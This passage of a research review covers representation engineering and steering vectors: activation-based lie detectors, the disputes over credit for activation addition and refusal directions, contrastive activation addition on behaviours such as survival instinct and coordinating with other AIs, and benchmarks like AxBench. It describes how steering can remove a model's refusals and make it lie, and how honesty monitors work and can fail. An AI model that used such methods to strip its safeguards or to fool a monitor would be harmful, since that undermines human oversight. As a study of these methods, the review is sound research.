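| Coin flips | 68.9 | 90.5 | 76.4 |
| Letter puzzles | 44.0 | 43.0 | 47.7 |

The phrase made little difference on most tasks, so those results are weak evidence of whether the directions reproduce its effect. The most informative task is coin flips, in which the model has to work out which way up a coin ends. The phrase raised accuracy on this task by 21.6 percentage points and the directions raised it by 7.5, about a third as much. In a version of the experiment with worked examples, the examples raised coin-flip accuracy from 68.9 to 96.5 per cent, while directions made from them raised it only to 70.3. Hu and colleagues also chose how strongly to apply the directions based on accuracy on each dataset, which probably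 overstates how well the method works.

They emphasise that the method is robust to the wording of the prompt. They measured this by adding up the differences in accuracy between every pair of wordings, so a lower total is better. On SVAMP the total for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 85.3 with prompts to 2.7 with directions, though on coin flips it rose from 13.8 to 16.4. But an edit that changes the model very little will also give similar answers whatever the wording. With LLaMA-2-7B, for example, worked examples cut accuracy on GSM8K from 26.0 to 4.6 per cent because the model started repeating the examples. The directions avoided this drop but, at 25.6 per cent, did not improve on asking the question alone.

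## How the paper was received and who had the idea first

Many early readers took up Zou and colleagues' comparison with brain scanning. On LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter quoted a social-media post that likened mechanistic interpretability to microbiology. The post argued that researchers needed neuro-imaging instead, and that *Representation Engineering* had now supplied it. It also suggested that this might be the research programme that solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

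### A blog post and a tutorial

Scott Alexander brought the paper to a wider audience on 8 January 2024 with *The Road To Honest AI*, an article on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine telling a model to name the capital of France truthfully, then telling it to lie, and noticing that the same few lights inside it turned green whenever it lied. Anyone who found such a pattern could monitor it as a rough lie detector, or change it to make the model more or less honest.

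Alexander also proposed uses that the paper had not tested. Turning down the vector for memorised quotations might stop models from reproducing newspaper articles. Researchers might also use the fact-editing method to convince an AI that pressing a red button would let it defeat humanity, and they could trust the AI slightly more if it did not press the button.

Alexander's boldest claim was that the honesty vector had settled whether models that hallucinate, or make things up, are mistaken or lying: "Turns out they're lying". The evidence doesn't support this. Zou and colleagues reported that their detector responded to invented facts, but it also responded when a model merely discussed lying, and they gave no false-alarm rate, so its response can't show that a model invented a court case on purpose.

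Alexander was more careful about the power-seeking vector, asking whether adding it made a model want power or just mention it more. He thought the difference might shrink once models act through what they write. He also said detecting an AI's plot helps only if people take the warning seriously.

Later that month Theia Vogel published *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a tutorial on Vogel's site vgel.me, along with repeng, a free software package that let readers try the method themselves. Vogel used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and called the steering vector a "control vector".

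To make an honesty vector, Vogel took about 300 simple true statements from Zou and colleagues' materials and cut each one off at many points. Each fragment appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be an untruthful one. The package recorded the activations at the last token, subtracted one from the other in each pair, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences at each layer. The whole process took just over a minute.

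Vogel then asked the model what it would tell its boss after partying late and missing the start of work. Without steering, the model's answer was an apology. When Vogel subtracted the vector at a strength of 2, the answer was that the sky had been green. At a strength of 1.5, it was a more plausible lie, that the party had been a work event. Vogel also made vectors for laziness, left-wing politics and the far future, and one for psychedelic drugs that turned a pitch for a television show into a long string of repeated letters.

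These are single answers chosen to entertain, so they don't measure how reliably the method works. Vogel also describes running PCA on the plain differences, without the sign reversal that Zou and colleagues used. PCA can then miss the concept altogether, as the earlier example with four differences showed. It may have worked here because fragments of different lengths separate the two personas by different amounts. If the differences are (1, 0), (2, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), they still vary mostly along the first axis after PCA subtracts their mean.

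Vogel also asked how control vectors compare with ordinary prompting, which Zou and colleagues had barely examined. Researchers answered that question later, with benchmarks.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning as the missing comparisons

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed early criticism, *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, in reply to the blog post. Alexander had compared the new method with a search for a single honesty neuron. Greenblatt agreed that such a search would probably work badly, but researchers already had a much better tool, the linear probe. With either a probe or a reading vector, the researcher takes the dot product of an activation and a fixed direction. The two methods differ only in how the researcher finds that direction.

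Greenblatt saw no evidence that linear artificial tomography (LAT) produced better readings than an ordinary trained probe. The paper compared five directions for utility, one of them from such a probe, and the probe read utility just as well. He thought this single experiment proved little either way, and was confused that the paper presented all five directions as versions of LAT. A probe might need more training examples than LAT, but he didn't consider this a serious obstacle to the uses Alexander had in mind.

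Greenblatt also doubted that working without labels was much of an advantage. LAT can do without them only if the concept is the main thing that varies across the texts; otherwise, it finds the wrong direction. Someone therefore has to build a collection of texts that meets this condition, which he considered similar in practice to labelling the data.

Greenblatt thought the natural baseline for control was ordinary fine-tuning, either on examples of good behaviour or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. He expected that representation engineering might need fewer examples, but Zou and colleagues had not run the comparison and he was unsure how much the saving mattered. It matters to someone like Vogel, who wants a new vector every minute, but less for the problem of the diamond in the vault, where people could collect plenty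 of examples without being able to trust the labels.

Greenblatt did credit the paper with explaining clearly how simple classifiers might detect things like power-seeking, with showing in more cases than contrast-consistent search had that researchers can sometimes do without labels, and with combining reading and control in one method. He thought it plausible that simple classifiers on a model's activations would catch bad behaviour that other methods miss, but he disputed the claim that this paper had made these classifiers much better.

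He noted that the difference between two groups' average activations gives a direction that works for both classifying and editing, though he didn't know whether anyone had used one direction for both before. White had done so with his smile vector in 2016.

### "There has been lying here"

Greenblatt's most interesting objection concerns what an honesty vector represents. He guessed that, even if the method works as intended, a high score for lying would mean that the model represents the text as containing lying, perhaps at that very word, rather than that it represents itself as about to lie. Adding the lying direction would then make the model behave as if there had been lying earlier in the text. Because a language model continues text in the style it has seen so far, it would lie more, much as it would after a prompt full of false answers.

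The difference matters for a monitor. If a model accurately summarises a swindler's letter, a detector for "this text contains lying" should give a high score and a detector for "I am about to lie" should give a low one. The scores should be reversed when the model is preparing its first lie in an otherwise honest conversation, which is when a warning would be most useful. The 2023 detector responds to phrases that only discuss lying, which fits Greenblatt's interpretation but doesn't prove it.

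Another part of Alexander's article supports the idea that earlier lies affect what a model does next. It describes a study by Brauner and colleagues, who detected when models were lying without looking inside them, by asking unrelated questions afterwards, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. In Alexander's explanation, a model that has just lied tends to stay in character as a liar and so gives more wrong answers.

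### Whether control confirms a reading

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped to lead the 2023 paper, had already answered a similar objection about linear probes. According to Greenblatt, he replied that the paper also uses its directions to edit the model. This matters because a probe can detect information that later layers ignore, while an edit tests whether they use it. In the experiment on utility, the trained probe's direction was good for reading utility but barely steered the model.

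Greenblatt agreed a direction that also steers the model might make a better classifier, but guessed that the benefit was moderate or zero. Zou and colleagues hadn't shown a case where ordinary probes gave bad readings and their method gave good ones. Greenblatt suggested that later researchers compare the methods on hard cases, where a classifier has to generalise in a particular way.

The reply that these vectors can control a model is therefore sound but limited. If steering works, the network doesn't ignore the direction, and a direction it ignored could easily stop tracking the concept in an unfamiliar situation. But steering can't show whether an honesty vector represents "there has been lying here" or "I am about to lie", because adding either one would probably make the model lie more. To tell them apart, a researcher would need texts like the swindler's letter, in which one is true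 and the other false.

### Task arithmetic and the dispute of May 2023

In May 2023, five months before *Representation Engineering* appeared, Hendrycks had himself criticized Alex Turner and his collaborators for saying too little about earlier research in their LessWrong post on activation addition. Hendrycks, who posts there as Dan H, had searched the post for task arithmetic and, after many minutes, found one sentence about it in a footnote.

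Task arithmetic adds and subtracts changes to a model's weights. Ilharco, Schmidt and colleagues introduced it in December 2022 in *Editing models with task arithmetic*. A researcher fine-tunes a model on some task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get a "task vector" $\tau$, then adds any multiple of it back:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\tau$$

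If fine-tuning moves two weights from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.7, 0.9), the task vector is (0.2, −0.1). Adding this vector to the original weights with a scale of $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model, while $\lambda = -1$ gives (0.3, 1.1) and pushes the model away from the task. A model can be made less toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic text and subtracting the resulting vector from the original weights. Vectors from different tasks can also be combined, and the paper used analogies between classifying pictures and sketches of objects to improve accuracy where few examples were available. The edited model needs no extra computation to run.

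Dan H argued that many forum readers had never seen this kind of vector arithmetic and would think Turner's team had invented it. He quoted an observer who called activation addition "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". He asked what it implied about the safety community's ability to notice progress elsewhere if outsiders had published a similar idea months earlier.

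Part of Dan H's complaint was mistaken, because an odd break in the formatting had made him think the related work section ended after two papers. Daniel Filan, another commenter, pointed out that it went on to cite Mikolov, Larsen, White, Radford and Upchurch, whose papers cover most of the history from word embeddings to image models. Dan H conceded the point but noted that those papers were much older. Oliver Habryka, a moderator, added that the comparisons with earlier work were about as detailed as those in a recent paper Dan H had co-written.

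The post also made a narrower claim than its admirers did. It said that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, but that its method was the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vectors. It defended this distinction by comparing activation addition with task arithmetic. Task arithmetic needs fine-tuning, with many training steps on a lot of data, whereas activation addition needs only a few ordinary runs of the model on a pair of short prompts.

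Dan H asked whether the method that used less compute performed worse. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) agreed that a direct comparison, perhaps on reducing toxicity, was a sensible request from a reviewer. Turner replied that he found the work on task vectors exciting and was highly uncertain about his own method. At worst, he wrote, it might make only superficial changes of style and probably matter less than task vectors. At best, it might switch a model's priorities on and off while it ran, and affect properties of the model that fine-tuning can't.

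The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, posting as jsteinhardt, made the fullest case for Dan H's side. He praised the post as more thorough than nearly everything else on the forum, but concluded that its authors had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them. He saw the existing papers as variations on one idea, which was to control a vision or language model by finding a direction, through training or averaging, and then modifying the model's activations or weights. He thought Dan H had focused too much on task arithmetic, because the closest comparison was the work on activation vectors in vision models.

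Steinhardt supported this by remarking that averaging is more or less one step of gradient descent. For a linear probe, this is exactly right. A probe whose weights start at zero gives every example a probability of one half. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, one training step of size $\eta$ changes its weights to

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two groups' average activations. The difference in means is thus the direction of a probe after one step. Further steps turn it towards whichever direction separates the examples best, and those steps can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues found that the difference in means steered LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers far better than a fully trained probe's weights did.

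His claim that weights and activations are interchangeable is also only roughly right. Adding a vector $v$ to a layer's output gives $Wh + v$, the same shift for every input, whereas changing the weights gives $(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h$, a shift that depends on the input $h$. The two methods are related, but it would take an experiment to find out whether they behave alike.

Turner thanked Steinhardt and said that the comment would improve the planned paper. The team moved its related work out of the footnotes and added a paragraph on task arithmetic. Both sides had a point. Activation addition was a new way to get a steering vector for a language model with very little computation, and the post had acknowledged most of the earlier work behind it. But the post also described the technique as a new way of interacting with language models, which encouraged readers to think that the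 whole idea was new.

### The dispute over refusal, 2024

In April 2024 Hendrycks again complained that a post had neglected earlier work, this time his own team's. The post, by Arditi and colleagues on the same forum, reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely governs whether it refuses harmful requests. It did not mention *Representation Engineering*. Andy Zou, the 2023 paper's first author, objected in comments that Hendrycks posted for him. Zou wrote that the paper's section on harmful requests "shows exactly this", and that a demonstration in its published code had used the same kind of vector to make a model comply.

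Arditi apologised for leaving out a section on related work, added one that cited the 2023 paper, and removed the instructions for citing the post. He still rejected the charge of duplication. He argued that the 2023 direction represented harmfulness, not refusal, because it separated harmful from harmless instructions even when a jailbreak had made the model obey both. He also said that the experiment had made one model, Vicuna-13B, refuse more often, while his team's main result was getting models to stop refusing and still write coherently. The demonstration in the code, he said, covered one prompt on one model, and his team hadn't known about it.

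Zou replied that making a model comply only required reversing the vector's sign. He added that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments would generally count as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he acknowledged that standards were looser for a blog post. Arditi's team had tried ordinary subtraction of the vector at particular layers, but could not consistently stop the refusals while keeping the text coherent.

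Nina Rimsky, whose earlier post had described steering a model to get around its refusals, agreed with Arditi on this point. She had found it easy to make a model refuse more or somewhat less, but hard to remove refusal completely without spoiling the text. She considered the new work an advance on both her post and the 2023 paper, though she agreed that a formal paper should cite the 2023 one.

In the emotion section of their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues had already shown that adding a happiness vector made a chat model comply with harmful requests. This is a precedent for bypassing refusal, but it provides little evidence about a direction for refusal, because they obtained the vector from stories about emotions.

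An edit to Zou's first comment also confused the argument. The comment originally said only that the paper had shown exactly this. The request for a citation appeared after Arditi had replied, which made his reply look like a refusal to cite. Another commenter, who knew the researchers behind the post, thought that they had handled credit badly at first and fixed it when pressed, but that the accusation of plagiarism was wrong because testing an idea in new settings and on larger models is original work. That seems fair. Hendrycks considered the matter resolved once Neel Nanda, one of those researchers, agreed on social media that the 2023 paper was highly relevant and said he would cite it.

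In both disputes, Dan H appealed to the standards of academic peer review. His own team's 2023 paper, *Representation Engineering*, circulated as a preprint, which researchers release without waiting for reviewers, and it is unclear whether it was ever peer reviewed. The paper on task arithmetic had appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Greenblatt's request for a comparison with fine-tuning was much like what Dan H had asked of Turner's team.

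### What the name covers

The rival groups also used different names. Turner's team coined "activation engineering" in its May 2023 post, by analogy with prompt engineering, and later defined it as "the inference-time modification of activations in order to control (or steer) model outputs". Inference is the stage when a trained model is in use, so this definition excludes any method that trains the model. It also excludes monitoring, which modifies nothing.

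Zou and colleagues' "representation engineering" covers both weights and activations. When someone on the forum described it as an activation-based approach, Dan H objected that many of the best methods, such as low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), modify the weights. He explained the name with the equation "Representations = {weights, activations}". He cited the same reason during the refusal dispute, and Rimsky replied that LoRRA changes weights only by fine-tuning them.

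His equating of the two is odd, because the paper itself describes representations as patterns of activity, which weights are not. In their 2025 survey, Wehner and colleagues give a better reason for preferring the name, which is that changing the weights also controls the representations.

Popular use of the term also varied. Vogel described representation engineering as reading a vector from activations or adding it to them "without prompt engineering or finetuning", which excludes LoRRA. The four accounts differ on which activities the term covers.

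| Account | Reading a concept | Editing activations at run time | Training weights to change activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, "activation engineering" | No | Yes | No |
| Vogel, "representation engineering" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zou and colleagues, "representation engineering" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wehner and colleagues, "representation engineering" | Only as a step towards control | Yes | Yes |

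Under the survey's definition, the lie detector that had impressed Alexander isn't representation engineering, because it only reads the model's representations and doesn't change them. LAT is still one way of carrying out the first stage, which the survey calls representation identification. Researchers can do this by comparing activations for contrasting inputs, as Zou and Turner did, by optimising a vector until the model produces the desired output, as Subramani and colleagues had done, or by learning features from activations without choosing a concept in advance. The survey then covers what form the representation takes, such as a straight line or a curved surface, and how to steer it.

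Wehner and colleagues' definition of representation engineering excludes activation patching, which replaces activations outright with those from another run, and methods that adjust only the input or the final choice of words. They take the field's name from the 2023 paper but credit Turner's and Li's teams with the initial work on activation steering.

By 2026 representation engineering had become part of mechanistic interpretability, the field Zou and colleagues had contrasted it with. A review of mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues covers "Representation Engineering and Steering" in a chapter that also includes comparing models and locating knowledge inside them. The review covers probes in an earlier chapter on interpreting a network's intermediate layers, so it separates reading representations from controlling them, which the 2023 paper had treated together.

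The change of category probably reflects a change in mechanistic interpretability as much as in representation engineering. Barez and colleagues describe the scope of mechanistic interpretability as still evolving and explain that scattered groups of researchers gradually gathered under the name. They count work from the 1980s as part of its history. If the field is that broad, the two approaches Zou and colleagues contrast, one studying representations and the other circuits, both belong to it.

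## After 2023: steering models while they run

Two months after *Representation Engineering* appeared, Turner and several other researchers published a steering method that uses hundreds of contrast pairs instead of one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat. (Nina Panickssery is the Nina Rimsky who took part in the dispute over refusal, and many papers cite the work under that name.)

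### Pairs that differ by one letter

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds its pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions about how a model would behave. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for yes and B for no. The researcher adds "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to the other, runs both through the model and records the residual stream at the added letter. The steering vector is the mean activation for answers that show the behaviour minus the mean activation for answers that don't.

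The answer letters also affect the activations. Suppose the difference in activations for each question has a part $b$ from the behaviour and a part $l$ from changing "B" to "A". The difference is $b + l$ when "A" shows the behaviour and $b - l$ when "B" does. If each letter shows the behaviour in half the questions, the average is $b$. If "A" always showed it, the vector would be $b + l$ and would also push the model towards the letter "A".

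Panickssery and colleagues checked their questions by plotting the activations along two principal components. The activations always separated by answer letter, and from about a third of the way through the network they also separated by behaviour. For refusal, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly, between layers 9 and 10 of the smaller model.

While the model writes, the researcher adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition had edited only the first few tokens of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that the vectors worked best at layer 13 of the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the larger one.

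### Which behaviours moved

They tested seven behaviours, mostly with questions others had written to test AI systems for dangerous tendencies. Corrigibility means accepting correction from people, myopic reward means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The table shows the average probability (%) that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the answer showing the behaviour on 50 new questions. "Prompt" means a written instruction to show the behaviour.

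| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added | Prompt alone | Prompt and vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 20 | 22 | 39 | 34 | 54 |
| Corrigibility | 45 | 57 | 83 | 79 | 93 |
| Hallucination | 42 | 54 | 78 | 52 | 87 |
| Myopic reward | 44 | 49 | 66 | 81 | 94 |
| Survival instinct | 28 | 35 | 63 | 52 | 78 |
| Sycophancy | 56 | 63 | 60 | 67 | 63 |
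| Refusal | 56 | 78 | 86 | 95 | 92 |

The vector moved six of the seven behaviours in both directions. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy in this test, but the vector worked as intended in one sample of free text from the smaller model. Asked about eating only dessert, the model called this a great idea with the vector added and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted.

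The vector alone beat the prompt alone on four behaviours and lost on three. Using both gave the highest score on five. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that better prompts might have worked better, and some of their prompts were weak. The prompt against coordinating with other AIs, for example, left the score at 22 per cent.

They reported that the vectors did little harm to general ability, measured on two-option exam questions from MMLU. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 63 per cent without steering and between 57 and 65 per cent with it. Subtracting the hallucination vector produced the lowest figure. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so this removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability by five points. Developers would want to make both edits, so the harm is more serious than the average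 makes it look.

### Whether it adds anything to fine-tuning

The developers of CAA expected it to work on top of fine-tuning. Once training has made a model choose "A" with near certainty, more training on the same question has almost no effect. But the activations after "A" and after "B" still differ, so the question can still yield a steering vector. Sceptics thought that ordinary training would remove sycophancy without a vector. An early test on sycophancy was inconclusive because both methods brought the score for written answers to about zero.

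The published paper compared the two methods more widely. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to pick the letter of the answer that showed each behaviour, then asked it open-ended questions. GPT-4 scored how strongly the written answers showed the behaviour, out of 10.

| Behaviour | No change | Vector added | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
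| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning alone raised the score more than the vector alone for five behaviours. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model helped in both directions for corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward. For refusal, adding the vector undid the effect of the training. Training the model to pick the letters of sycophantic answers did not make its written answers sycophantic, while the vector made them slightly sycophantic.

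This supports only the limited claim that CAA can add something to one simple kind of fine-tuning for some behaviours. The researchers did not tune the training settings. They also trained on answer letters and tested on prose, so the experiment measured how well each method carries over from one format to the other. Someone who wants less sycophantic prose could fine-tune on examples of it, but the paper doesn't compare the vector with that. CAA uses less computation, but the difference is small, since making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor and fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

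### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average over 50 questions can hide the ones where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. If steering shifts the model one unit towards the behaviour on seven questions out of ten and one unit away from it on the other three, the average effect is 0.4, which looks like a modest success.

Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of CAA varied greatly from input to input. They used the term "anti-steerable" for inputs on which it had the opposite of the intended effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, put the share of such inputs in that study at between 3 and 50 per cent, depending on the case.

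Part of the cause was a bias towards particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", which remained even when the training questions balanced those answers. Steering also worked less well when Tan and colleagues changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour. According to Braun, most behaviours that were hard to steer in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat were also hard in Qwen-14B-Chat, so the difficulty seems to come more from the behaviour and its questions than from the model.

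Because steering shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, the multiplier alone doesn't determine how strongly the steered model shows a behaviour, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out.

### Predicting which vectors will fail

Braun studied 36 sets of questions, each about a different behaviour, to find out why some vectors fail. For each set, Braun made a CAA vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, using LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The measure was the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two answers:

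$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

An input is anti-steerable if adding the vector lowers $m$. For each behaviour, Braun averaged $m$ over the test questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the averages, then ranked the behaviours by slope.

One good predictor of steerability was how closely a behaviour's individual differences matched the direction of their average. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another gives (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both average to (1, 0), so they have the same steering vector. But each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that vector in the first case and only 0.45 in the second. Behaviours like the first were easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. Their vectors also stabilised with fewer examples, although for most behaviours 150 questions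 gave a vector almost identical to one made from 500.

The other predictor was how well the activations for the two answers separated along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average scores of the two groups, and the $s$ terms are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ were easier to steer.

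Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, which added instructions, worked examples or both. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours stayed hard to steer. Braun concludes that CAA fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. But some sets of questions might mix several behaviours, which would also scatter the differences. The evidence consists of correlations across behaviours in one model, so it can't separate these explanations. Still, a developer can calculate both predictors from the training activations beforehand, so they are useful as a warning that steering may fail.

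### Methods that worked on the first models tested

Most steering papers report results on a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not test CAA, so their results are evidence about steering research more broadly, not about CAA's success rate.

One of the methods, DoLa, changes the model's output probabilities and leaves its activations alone. It converts an earlier layer's activation into a prediction for the next token and favours tokens whose probability has risen since then:

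$$\hat p(x) \propto \frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

If "Paris" rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while "London" stays at 0.3, the ratios are 6 and 1, and "Paris" gets a final probability of 0.86. DoLa first discards tokens that are very unlikely at the final layer. On TruthfulQA's MC1 score, it raised the original LLaMA-7B from 26 to 32 per cent. Of the nine other models, only one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, even though Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings for each model. DoLa relies on the right answer gaining probability gradually through the layers, but in several models the right and wrong answers both stayed near zero and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing layers did not distinguish them.

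The two other methods use a vector in place of the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten worked examples, and the researcher adds it to the activations for a prompt with none. A task vector is the activation from a single prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation for a prompt with none. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capital cities and translation. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least half, or at least nine tenths, of the accuracy the model reached with five worked examples.

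| Method | At least half | At least nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47 | 20 |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76 | 52 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 35 |

These figures are best cases, because Da Silva and colleagues used the best layer for every combination. They found no clear pattern in the models' size, design or training that explained the results. A method that works on two or three models may therefore fail on the next, and a user can't predict this from the model's specifications.

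### Steering with features from sparse autoencoders

For every method so far, someone has to choose a concept and find examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns many directions at once from unlabelled activations. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, leaving out some constants:

$$a_i = \sigma(h \cdot w_i^{\text{enc}} + b_i), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i a_i\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

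Each $a_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero, and $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. Training brings the sum $\hat h$ close to $h$ while penalising the use of many features at once. For example, if the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.2, 1.6) could be a mixture of the first two or twice the third. The penalty favours the second description because it uses only one feature. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the activation has numbers, which fits the superposition hypothesis.

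Because the autoencoder's features come without names, an automated system usually writes a description of each one, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and a user picks a feature by its description. To steer, the user can add the feature's direction like any other steering vector. Templeton and colleagues (2024) instead clamped the feature, holding its strength at a chosen value.

Early results were mixed. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (text search patterns) in its code, and got the best available trade-off. But Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that steering with features had unpredictable effects and could harm a model's general abilities.

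### AxBench and the published record disagree

The 2025 survey by Wehner and colleagues collected published comparisons between representation engineering and other methods, in which steering tended to outperform both prompting and fine-tuning. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods directly on the same tasks, and prompting performed best.

AxBench takes 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features. For each concept, Wu and colleagues built 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the model under test wrote the rest. They used these to steer Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small models from Google, while the models followed ordinary instructions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the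 three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \frac{1}{s_3}}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, but a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. A method therefore scores zero if it fills the answer with the concept but turns it into gibberish. For the steering vectors, Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other half to test it.

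They also measured how well the methods detect a concept in a text, using AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is chance). The table gives averages for the main methods.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
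| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Simply having a language model write a prompt for each concept steered better than any other method. The best steering vector came from ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. It came close to prompting on the smaller model, where prompting scored about 0.7, but fell far behind on the larger one, where prompting scored 1.07.

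The linear probe was among the best at detection and among the worst at steering, as it had been for truthfulness and utility in 2023. When Wu and colleagues picked SAE features using the labelled examples instead of the written descriptions, detection rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

AxBench is not a fair test of every method in the table. Its version of linear artificial tomography pairs activations at random and omits the question about the concept, which the 2023 paper had found important. Because different models wrote the two halves of the training data, the difference in means may also reflect differences in writing style. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on detection, so much of that test may depend on vocabulary. The automated descriptions tend to cover narrow concepts tied to particular words, which may explain part of the SAEs' poor results.

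The two verdicts are still compatible. Most of the survey's comparisons come from papers that proposed a new steering method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, compared their method with weak prompts, though they were open about it. Researchers are also more likely to publish a method that outperforms others. Published comparisons also mostly cover a few behaviours that the researchers chose, while AxBench covers 500 concepts that Wu and colleagues sampled from a list.

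The tasks differ too. In AxBench, a model has to work a concept into its answer, which is easy to request in a prompt. A vector has a better chance against prompting on traits such as corrigibility, where a model may not fully follow a written instruction. AxBench also doesn't test prompting and steering together, the combination that gave CAA its best results.

AxBench is the better guide for getting a model to write about a given subject, because it compares methods on the same task and uses carefully written prompts. The result for larger models suggests that prompting's lead may grow as models get better at following instructions. The survey's finding is better evidence that steering can help with particular behaviours than that it generally works better than prompting.

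### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

The linear probe in AxBench steered weakly. In August 2026, Torop and colleagues found vectors that detect a concept accurately but reliably suppress it when added, which they call inverted steering vectors.

One study examined the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The concepts were corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. For each head that detected a concept well, the study added the difference-in-means vector at more than 40 strengths and discarded the strengths that broke the model's answers. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had a detection score of 0.97, yet each increase in its strength across the range made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

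Because Torop and colleagues selected the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest normal ones for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, their results show that inverted vectors exist in all three models, but not how common they are. Unlike the reversal on Tan and colleagues' anti-steerable inputs, this reversal holds on average over all the inputs, so anyone who notices it can easily fix it by subtracting the vector instead of adding it.

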